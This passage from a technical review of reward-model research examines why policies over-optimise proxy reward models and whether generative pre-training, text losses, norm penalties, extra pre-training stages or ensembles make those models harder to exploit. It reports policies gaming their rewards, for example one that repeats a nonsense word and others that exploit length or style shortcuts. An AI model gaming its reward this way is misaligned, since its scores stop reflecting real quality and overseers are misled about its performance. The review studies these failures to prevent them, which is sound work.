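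In the derivation, the reward completely determines π*, but GRM replaces π* with a separate word-predicting layer that shares only features with the reward head. Yang and colleagues made this change because calculating Z(x) exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. As a result, the word-predicting layer could give preferred answers a high probability while the reward head still scored something else too highly. The derivation therefore motivates the text loss but doesn't guarantee that GRM limits what a policy can exploit.

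### Accuracy on new data

The main experiments used Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter language model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. The preference data came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from this collection, on HHH-Alignment, which tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

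| Comparisons | Reward model | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
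| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons and the ordinary model trained on 400,000 had nearly the same held-out accuracy, 71.5% and 72.1%, but GRM scored 5.3 points higher on HHH-Alignment. Its advantage on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't come only from learning the training task better.

If the theoretical arguments are right, pre-training should matter most when labels are few. As expected, GRM's lead on held-out pairs shrank from 2.9 points with 8,000 comparisons to 1.1 with 400,000. On HHH-Alignment, the lead was 6.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points, with no clear trend. This fits the idea that extra labels from one source don't determine how a model should judge answers from another.

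When trained on 40,000 or more comparisons, the model with frozen features did worst on every test, so pre-trained features alone are not enough. Ten times as many comparisons barely changed its held-out accuracy, which suggests that the features were limiting it. With only 8,000 comparisons, it beat the ordinary model on HHH-Alignment, as the distortion theory predicts. With more comparisons, adapting the features helped more than it hurt.

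GRM's default reward head has two layers, while the ordinary model's has one, so the head might explain some of the gain. Yang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models with the same one-layer head on RewardBench, a set of tests covering chat, safety and reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the text loss raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 comparisons and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. Much of the gain with 40,000 comparisons came from the reasoning tests, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, reached 79.7% on the reasoning tests, so the ordinary model's low score on them was evidently easy to improve without the text loss.

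### Preserving features or learning from good answers

Because the text loss trains on preferred answers, it might help by teaching the network what good answers look like, without preserving anything from pre-training. To check this, Yang and colleagues report an experiment in an appendix where they applied the text loss to samples from a pre-training collection of web pages, scientific papers and books, which contained no information about preferences. They used as many samples as there were comparisons.

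| Text used for the added loss | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 comparisons | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Pre-training text | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| Preferred answers | 78.7% | 79.8% |

Predicting general text gave half of the gain with 40,000 comparisons and almost all of it with 400,000. This is the best evidence in the study that continued text prediction is itself useful. The other half of the gain at 40,000 could come from the information in the preferred answers, or just from text closer in style to the test.

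Li and colleagues found that predicting text without the label did not improve worst-group accuracy, which appears to conflict with these results. But their models had no pre-trained features to preserve, and they tested a known shortcut, whereas HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench test reward models on data from new sources. Continued text prediction could preserve useful features without stopping a reward model from preferring longer answers.

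Accuracy also depends on α, the weight of the text loss. With 40,000 comparisons and the ordinary next-word loss, HHH-Alignment accuracy was 80.7% at α = 0.001 but only 72.4% at α = 0.005. The researchers compared weights by their scores on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. If they used those scores to choose the weight, the reported gains are somewhat optimistic.

Most of the training used LoRA, which leaves the base weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, so even the ordinary reward model had some protection against forgetting. The text loss also helped when the team trained every weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a larger dataset. That model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same base model and data.

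### Optimising against the reward model

Yang and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' method to test exploitation. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 20,000 comparisons and the same 2-billion-parameter starting policy for every proxy.

The first test used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt. Scores start at zero for a single answer. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the answers GRM selected reached an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary model. For some of the other methods, the gold score flattened or fell beyond a KL divergence of 4, or roughly 150 answers per prompt, even though the proxy score kept rising.

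In reinforcement learning, the ordinary reward models' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. With GRM, both scores rose together. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the reward kept the policy near its starting point. This made the test severe, and the ordinary models might have done better under the penalties that developers commonly use.

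GRM also held up better when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Its gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly, while over-optimisation got worse for most of the other methods. At that error rate, each label carries at most 0.19 bits of information, so 20,000 labels carry less than half a kilobyte. Like Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with random wrong labels, this result is good evidence of resistance to overfitting, but not of resistance to shortcuts.

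The gold model is imperfect. It was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the proxies' prompts and answers, and it comes from the same Mistral family as the larger proxies. GPT-4o, an independent judge, gave similar results on 100 prompts. The policy trained against GRM beat the one trained against the ordinary model by 68 to 27 with the smaller reward models and by 73 to 21 with the larger ones.

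In the sample answers to a question about getting a kite into the air, a policy trained against the lowest score from three ordinary reward models repeated a nonsense word many times, while the policy trained against GRM gave detailed instructions with headings and bullet points. The second answer was far better, but a reward model biased towards length and formatting would also favour it, so the example doesn't rule out that bias in GRM.

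All the reward models in the study started from a trained base model, so the experiments measure the effect of preserving that model's abilities during reward training. The base model learned those abilities from instruction-tuning as well as generative pre-training.

### A rival explanation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimisation to the size of a reward model's internal features. A reward head computes

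score = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where w is the vector of the head's weights, h is the hidden state (the vector of features for an answer), ψ is the angle between them, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length, or norm. In their experiments, ‖w‖ stayed close to 1. Training therefore widened the gaps between scores mainly by changing the hidden states, whose norms became increasingly uneven.

Uneven norms can produce errors that a policy could exploit. Suppose ‖w‖ is 1. An answer with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 8. An answer with a norm of 50 and a cosine of only 0.2 scores 10, so it ranks higher even though it points in a much less favourable direction.

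As a remedy, Hong and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of the average score in each training batch. They argue that it restrains extreme scores and so reduces the variation in norms. But the formula as written penalises only the average, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10 has the same penalty, zero, as one with scores of 1 and −1. The penalty does fix the arbitrary constant that the preference loss leaves free. They did measure less variation in norms with the penalty, but the reason is less direct than they suggest.

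They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons and varied the prompts and the sources of the answers separately. On new prompts, an ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold model fell from 0.705 when the answers came from the same language models as in training to 0.587 when they came from others. The penalised models agreed best with the gold model in all four combinations of old and new prompts and answer sources.

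Some of the alternative losses they tried support their account. A loss that further widened the gaps between scores consistently reduced accuracy, and one that stopped rewarding wide gaps sometimes improved it. But a loss that normalised the scores, which should have removed the influence of norms, did worse than the ordinary loss in every case. The norm of a hidden state apparently also carries some useful information.

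The penalty helped in reinforcement learning too. In the second half of training, the policy's gold score kept rising with the penalised reward model but stopped improving with an ordinary one. In a larger experiment, the policy trained with the penalised model gave answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots. These results suggest that the penalised model relied less on length, which the GRM experiments didn't establish.

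The accuracy results on fixed pairs are more mixed. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs, which differ only subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score barely changed (70.1% to 70.0%).

If this account is right, developers could reduce over-optimisation with a simple penalty instead of a text loss. The two explanations are compatible, however. A network that must keep predicting words can't change its hidden states freely, so a text loss might also limit the variation in norms. Hong and colleagues compared their penalty with other preference losses but not with a text loss. All their reward models started from pre-trained networks, so their experiments don't show whether pre-training makes norms more or less even.

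### Using the language model's probabilities as the reward

If keeping a text-prediction loss is good for a reward model, it might seem better still to do without the reward head and read the reward from the language model's probabilities. This is called an implicit reward:

reward = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the model after training on preferences and π_ref is the model before it. With β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability has risen from −100 to −90 has a reward of 1. Developers can train an implicit reward with the same base model, data and Bradley-Terry loss as a reward head.

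In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that implicit reward models rely much more on the exact words of an answer than models with a reward head do. They trained both kinds to prefer four handwritten answers that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases with the same meaning, the models with a reward head were still right every time, while the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time.

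A simplified case explains part of this failure. Suppose the features are frozen, every answer is a single word, and every training pair labels "Yes" as better than "No". The loss depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, so training changes the output weights for these two words only. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" can then change only by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal and the model can't rank one above the other. A reward head computes its score from features instead of words, so if "Sure" has features similar to those of "Yes", its score rises too.

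The implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing when answers are longer. If two words would work equally well, making one more probable tends to make the other less probable. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase, even though the two have similar features.

The reward heads succeeded because the features already placed answers with similar meanings close together. To check this, Razin and colleagues found the direction in the features that best separates preferred from rejected training answers. This direction also ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them in models without instruction-tuning. This is fairly direct evidence that generative pre-training gives reward models features that let them generalise beyond particular wordings, at least for a distinction as simple as agreement.

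The same weakness appeared when the researchers trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on real preference data from a general chat dataset. Reward heads usually did better than implicit rewards on ordinary test pairs and on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, although both lost accuracy on the reworded answers. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects, implicit rewards did as well or better. Implicit rewards are therefore weaker on changes in wording, but not on all unfamiliar data.

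Another proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to recognise good answers and also to produce them, which is often harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward model identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the reward head, but generated no correct routes.

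These results help explain why the details of GRM matter. One of its alternative text losses, DPO, is also the loss used to train an implicit reward. With 40,000 comparisons, GRM reached 71.6% accuracy on HHH-Alignment using DPO, compared with 78.7% using the loss that raises the probability of preferred answers. In both versions the reward head gives the score and the word-predicting layer only constrains the features, so that layer's sensitivity to wording affects the reward indirectly.

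### Generative reward models

A generative reward model also uses the word-predicting layer, but to predict a judgment of the answer instead of measuring how probable the answer's words are. In a simple version, the prompt includes a question about whether the answer is good, and the score is the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about reward heads also hold for this kind of model. It therefore avoids the implicit reward's dependence on wording, but that doesn't make it more robust than a reward head.

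Reward models that keep a text-generation objective don't need a randomly initialized output layer, so they should in principle suffer less from the distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe. They can also generate reasoning before giving a verdict. Raychev and colleagues found that this improved the reward model's accuracy but usually didn't improve the policy. Developers can also add an extra stage of pre-training, as in GRAM. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, policies learned to exploit generative reward models too.

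## Reward models given an extra pre-training stage

The Generalizable Reward Model predicts text while it learns from preference labels. Developers can also add a separate training stage after ordinary language pre-training and before training on the small set of human comparisons. The data for this stage are cheap because nobody has to be paid to label them. They include votes on websites, outputs from stronger and weaker language models, and answers with no labels at all. Some versions of the stage use a generative objective, while others only train the network to rank answers or tell them apart. In every case, the reward model trained without this stage still starts from a pre-trained language model, so these experiments measure the value of extra pre-training rather than of pre-training itself.

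### Learning from votes on websites

Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced this stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and called it preference model pre-training. They trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on pairs from three sources. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers. Each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with three upvotes (score 3) therefore beats an unaccepted one with one upvote (score 1). Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments, and Wikipedia 1.4 million edits that undid vandalism. At one bit each, these labels total about a megabyte, some 200 times as much as 40,000 human comparisons.

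They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets about summaries, everyday events and moral judgements. With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the preference model's accuracy, but they didn't train policies to test this.

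The format of the training pairs affected accuracy. Some models learned from binary comparisons, made by splitting each ranked pair of answers, A and B, in two. In one comparison, the model should prefer A, the better answer, with the word "GOOD" in front of it to A with "BAD" in front. In the other, it should prefer B with "BAD" to B with "GOOD". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, these models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models that had learned to prefer A to B directly. With 5,000 pairs, they were 2 points more accurate.

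Their explanation is that detailed preferences are hard to unlearn. A model trained on rankings learns a detailed ordering of answers, which fine-tuning must first undo if human labellers would order them differently, while a model trained only to sort answers into good and bad has less to unlearn.

They tested this explanation with 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. They pre-trained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. Models pre-trained on orders with more swaps needed more labels, and beyond a certain number of swaps they did worse than a model without the extra stage. A model that had learned only which symbols belonged to the top half did about as well as one trained on a moderately scrambled order. The experiment supports the explanation, but the symbols have no content, so the models had to memorise the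 order instead of working it out from features. It also shows that an extra stage can do harm if it teaches preferences that people don't share.

The binary format may also make length bias harder to learn, because both sequences in a pair contain the same answer. A model can't rank them correctly just by adding points for length. It would have to learn that long answers go with the word "GOOD", which is a more complicated rule.

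### Ranking alone transferred badly

Askell and colleagues found that models given the extra stage with only the ranking loss did better than models without the stage when labels were very few, but fell behind as labels increased. Training only to predict the better sequence in each pair made little difference. Models trained with both losses consistently learned from fewer labels.

They suggest that ranking alone tends to teach "trivial" features, such as length and word frequency, and that predicting the text forces the model to use more substantial ones. This is close to the claim that generative pre-training protects against shortcuts, and the results fit it. But the evidence is indirect, because they did not measure how much each model relied on length.

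The text loss may also have helped because it taught the model to predict text given a label at the beginning. In the binary format, the better sequence is either "GOOD" followed by a good answer or "BAD" followed by a bad one. The same arrangement raised worst-group accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments with generative classifiers. If this is why the text loss helped, ordinary text prediction would help less.

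Askell and colleagues averaged two summary-scoring models, one given the extra pre-training stage on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange. Averaging raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. In theory, the gain should be small if both models inherit their errors from the same language pre-training, but they had also been fine-tuned on the same summaries, which could have led to shared errors too.

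### More votes and larger models

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) expanded this approach to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and to Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no text loss, so their stage is purely discriminative. They tested the models periodically during this stage on preference data from other sources, before any fine-tuning on human comparisons.

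The results differed by kind of test:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or is well written but off the point, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and code with checkable answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while small ones improved little or not at all.
- On subjective tests, which record the tastes of a limited number of people or of an AI judge, there was no clear trend.

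The adversarial results are the most relevant to shortcuts, since a reward model that relies on polish or length should fail these tests. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little preference training. But the tests use flaws that people designed, and a policy may find others. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since wider score gaps on correctly ranked pairs reduce it too.

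They attribute the results on the subjective tests to the models becoming more neutral about style as training continued, while some of the tests reward long or elaborate answers. If so, agreement with human labels can understate a model's robustness, because a model that stops relying on length loses points whenever the labels favour longer answers. Fine-tuning on such labels could then teach the model to prefer longer answers again.

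Ranking alone worked here, although it had transferred very badly in 2021. Wang, Lin and colleagues even used the format that Askell and colleagues had found inferior, plain pairs ordered by votes. The difference may come from the newer base models, which had seen far more text, or from the training steps, which each averaged over 10,000 pairs instead of 512, but no experiment isolates the reason.

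They also fine-tuned the models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the extra pre-training improved performance on many important subtasks by more than 5%, and on some by more than 10% when there were few comparisons. In the team's own reinforcement learning, it raised scores on internal evaluations by 4% to 8%. These figures show that the reward model was more useful, but they don't measure whether policies exploited it less.

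### Fewer labels do not mean fewer exploits

The largest gain in label efficiency comes from *CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to describe code from GitHub. Two other models, with 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, then wrote new code from each description, and the reward model learned to prefer the larger model's code. It also learned to predict the preferred code, so its objective combined ranking and generation, as Askell and colleagues' did. The dataset contained 28 million files and 19 billion tokens.

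After an extra pre-training stage, a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on 500 labelled mathematics examples matched one fine-tuned on 40,000 examples without that stage. When fine-tuned on the full dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked 92.7% of held-out mathematics pairs correctly with the stage and 87.8% without it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81.9% and 72.3%.

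Such gains are weak evidence that a reward model is harder to exploit, because a model can also learn a shortcut from fewer labels. In the invented example with quality and length, one reward model was sixteen times easier to exploit than another with the same accuracy. A stage that trained the model to favour length would help it reach that accuracy with fewer labels.

In one experiment, Askell and colleagues replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. The extra pre-training stage then transferred much better to HellaSwag, a test about everyday events. The wrong answers in HellaSwag are also all machine-written, so the model may have become more accurate partly by recognising machine-written text, which isn't what the test is meant to measure.

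The labels in *CodePMP* have a similar weakness. The preferred code is always the larger model's, whether or not it works. The two models' code is almost the same length, averaging 195 and 190 tokens, so the reward model can't rely on length to tell them apart, but it could still learn to recognise the larger model's style.

Average accuracy can mislead because the extra stage improved results in some categories of RewardBench, a general benchmark, and worsened them in others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 90.5% on ordinary chat pairs but fell from 53.5% to 43.6% on Chat Hard, where the worse answer in each pair is deliberately misleading. The larger model improved slightly on Chat Hard, from 50.2% to 53.7%, but declined on safety, from 52.4% to 49.1%.

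Yu and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter reward model under best-of-n sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K. These problems have known answers, so responses can be checked without a gold reward model, which might share the proxy's errors. The table gives the share of selected answers that were correct.

| Model writing the answers | Problems | Best of 4: without the stage | Best of 4: with | Best of 256: without the stage | Best of 256: with |
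|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | GSM8K | 85.4% | 89.3% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | MATH | 69.0% | 72.4% | 61.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | 96.0% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH | 79.8% | 82.0% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Selecting from 256 answers instead of 4 gave worse results in every row, a clear case of over-optimisation. On MATH, the extra stage roughly halved the decline, from 7.6 to 3.4 points with one model and from 4.6 to 2.2 with the other. On GSM8K, it did not reduce the decline (2.9 points without the stage and 3.4 with it for the smaller model), although the reward model with the extra stage was better at every n. Best of 256 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, so this is a mild test compared with reinforcement learning.

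### Learning to write both answers

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, tested a stage that is generative throughout. Given a prompt x, the model learns to write two answers one after the other, by minimising

loss = −log π(y_a, y_b | x),

where π is the probability the model assigns to the pair of answers. It isn't told which is better. In the next stage it reads the prompt and both answers and learns to output "A" or "B" for the better one.

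The unlabelled data were less independent of the labels than the description suggests. Wang, Gan and colleagues took 400,000 labelled pairs from Unified-Feedback and withheld the labels during the first stage, so the model trained on the same kind of text that it would later score. They started from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions.

The second stage used label smoothing at 90% certainty, so the loss becomes

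loss = −log σ(d) + 0.1 × d,

where d is the model's internal score for the correct letter minus its score for the other. Unlike the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, this one reaches a minimum when σ(d) = 0.9, which happens at d = log 9, or about 2.2, so training stops widening the gap.

Four results on RewardBench for the 3-billion-parameter model separate the effects of pre-training and smoothing:

| | No label smoothing | Label smoothing |
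|---|---|---|
| No extra stage | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| Extra stage | 82.1% | 83.6% |

The extra stage adds a little over 3 points either way, and smoothing adds about 1.5. In the model with 8 billion parameters, removing the stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. Training the model to write only the first answer lowered the score by 1.9 points, so learning how one answer relates to another also helps.

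Wang, Gan and colleagues then optimised against their reward models using best-of-n sampling with up to 244 answers, and scored the results with a gold model trained on separate preference data. For the baseline reward models, gold scores began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 3, or about 54 answers per prompt, while GRAM largely avoided the decline. The proxy scores are harder to interpret because they came from a different reward model than the one that selected the answers.

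During reinforcement learning, the baselines' gold scores fell early while their proxy scores rose, but with GRAM both rose together. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with a standard set of answers. The starting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 3.1%. Training against a generative reward model without the extra stage raised this to 5.8%, or to 7.9% with a conventional form of label smoothing, and training against GRAM raised it to 11.1%. Because the win rates are adjusted for length, GRAM's advantage is unlikely to have come from longer answers.

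This is the most direct evidence that a generative stage can make reward models harder to exploit. The closest comparison, 11.1% against 7.9%, doesn't fully isolate the effect of that stage, because GRAM's form of smoothing differs from the baseline's and was slightly more accurate in other tests. The generative stage also gave GRAM an extra pass over text like its labelled data, so the experiment doesn't show that generation was what helped.

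### A benefit that accuracy did not reveal

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used a very different objective. Their method, POLAR, trains a model to tell which outputs came from the same source. A language model writes two continuations of a prompt, A₁ and A₂, and another language model writes a third, B. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B)),

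where r scores how similar two outputs are. The reward model never learns to generate text, so the stage is discriminative even though it requires no human labels. It is also enormous. The team collected 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 language models, including intermediate checkpoints of one model.

Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 prompts, each with three outputs that people had ranked. During policy training, POLAR compares each answer with a good reference answer and rewards similarity. Ordinary reward models don't have these references, so they ran controls to separate the effect of the references from that of the extra pre-training stage. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning. Its average beforehand was 56.5.

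| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stage and reference answers | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Reference answers only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Neither | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The extra pre-training stage accounts for about 3 points at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger. Reward models without it were still competitive at predicting human preferences, so measuring only accuracy would have shown little reason to include it. The two sizes of POLAR were about equally accurate, but a Llama policy scored 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller.

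The same policy scored 60.5 when trained with a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model, well below the 63.2 it reached with POLAR. But it scored 60.8 with the 7-billion-parameter control that had reference answers and no extra pre-training stage, so reference answers and fine-tuning data were enough to match WorldPM.

Dou and colleagues give reward hacking as one reason for their method, but final benchmark scores don't measure reward hacking directly. A policy can score badly because it exploited the reward model or because it learned little from the reward. Telling these apart would require tracking both the reward and an independent measure of quality throughout training, as Wang, Gan and colleagues did.

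### Generation or more relevant data

Discriminative stages helped in *WorldPM* and POLAR without any text-prediction loss, so the benefit doesn't require generative training. All these stages, whatever their objective, give the model practice with something close to its eventual task, usually with several answers to one prompt, and that may be why they help.

GRAM's results on summarisation partly support this. Wang, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries after a first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of different kinds:

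| Text in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| No first stage | 56.5% |
| General pairs, summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

More relevant text helped, but pairs on other subjects accounted for well over half of the largest gain. Yu and colleagues likewise found that pairs made from GitHub code prepared a reward model for mathematics better than pairs from Stack Exchange and Reddit did.

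Relevant data need not be about the same subject, though. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy was 84.4% with pairs from all of Stack Exchange and 83.3% with pairs from its mathematics board alone. It was 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora, another question-and-answer site, although their subjects are presumably closer to general chat. Careful votes on good answers may matter more than the answers' subject.

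A better way to isolate the effect of generation is to change the objective while keeping the text the same. Askell and colleagues did this and found that text prediction alone added almost nothing, which seems to conflict with GRAM's results. But their models predicted web posts, which are much like ordinary pre-training text, whereas GRAM's predicted pairs of chatbot answers. Together, the results suggest that a generative stage helps when its text is new to the model and close to the task.

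Yu and colleagues made the same comparison with a small reward model, which they tested with best-of-n sampling. With 256 answers per MATH problem, the model chose a correct answer 36.2% of the time after training on ranking alone, 37.2% after code prediction alone and 41.0% after both. On GSM8K, going from 32 answers to 256 lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 0.9 points for the models trained on one objective but raised it by 0.9 points for the model trained on both. The GSM8K differences are small, but they fit Askell and colleagues' finding that text prediction is most useful when combined with ranking.

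None of these studies compared objectives on the same text and then trained policies against the resulting reward models. POLAR's data would suit such a test, since a control model could learn to predict the text that POLAR learned to tell apart. The extra stage for the 7-billion-parameter model ran on 912 processors for 175 hours, but Dou and colleagues also trained versions with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on at most 54 billion tokens, and a comparison at that scale would take far less compute.

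## Comparisons of reward models built on different pre-trained models

Adding a pre-training stage changes how much a reward model has learned, and usually its accuracy too. Researchers can instead change only the base model and keep the preference data and training settings fixed. If the resulting reward models are equally accurate on held-out pairs but consistently disagree elsewhere, the preference labels didn't determine the scores in those cases, and the differences come from the base models. These comparisons measure how strong the prior from pre-training is, but not whether it is a good one.

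### Five pre-training runs that differ only by chance

The most tightly controlled comparison used T5, a network that learns to fill in passages missing from web text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant.

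All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

However, they chose quite different outputs. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same output from 16 candidates. By chance, they would agree about 6% of the time.

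| Parameters | Summaries: same pre-training run | Summaries: different runs | Replies: same pre-training run | Replies: different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time at every size. Models from the same run disagreed less often. They still disagreed sometimes because fine-tuning also has a random element.

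These disagreements matter because a reward model overestimates the outputs it selects. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose by 2.21. The gain was 1.96 when models from the same pre-training run scored the selected summaries, and only 1.68 when models from other runs did. About a quarter of the original gain was therefore overestimation, and scoring with models from the same run missed a little over half of it. For the two smaller model sizes, that share was over 70%. An evaluator built on the same base model as the reward model will miss this part of the error.

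Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from a policy throughout reinforcement learning and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings differed more as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pre-training runs.

This supports the theoretical argument that a reward model's starting point determines its behaviour where the labels don't. It's less clear whether pre-training narrows the range of possible solutions. Erhan and colleagues found that pre-trained image classifiers ended up more alike than randomly initialised ones, but the T5 experiment has no randomly initialised group for comparison, so we can't tell whether 40% agreement is high or low. Two reward models could also disagree without either being worse, if they choose different summaries of equal quality.

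### Combining reward models from separate runs

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member reward model ensemble to test whether averaging cancels more errors when the members come from different pre-training runs. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pre-training run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while each member of a pre-training ensemble comes from a separate pre-training run.

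The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if a model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt, so combining scores from different models requires a small change to the loss. Suppose one model scores two answers 11 and 10, and another scores them 0 and 1. If the ensemble uses the lower score for each answer, both scores come from the second model, and the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps each pair of scores centred near zero. They tried combining the models' scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

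They used each ensemble to select the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5 reward model then compared the selected summary with one from the unoptimised policy. The table shows how often it preferred the selected summary when the ensembles used the mean:

| Parameters per model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pre-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
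| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The pre-training ensemble did best at every size. Five 770-million-parameter models from separate runs did about as well together as a single 3-billion-parameter model. On assistant replies, with 32 candidates and 3 billion parameters per model, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy can move much further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to convergence under KL penalties of different strengths. A weaker penalty allows more optimisation, so a fall in the larger model's score when the penalty is weakened is a sign of over-optimisation. These are the scores for summaries at the two weakest penalties, again using the mean:

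| Reward used in training | 770 million: penalty 0.03 | 770 million: penalty 0.01 | 220 million: penalty 0.03 | 220 million: penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Pre-training ensemble | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With 220 million parameters, all three policies got worse, although the one trained against the pre-training ensemble declined less. With 770 million, only the policy trained against the pre-training ensemble continued to improve. With 3 billion, all three improved.

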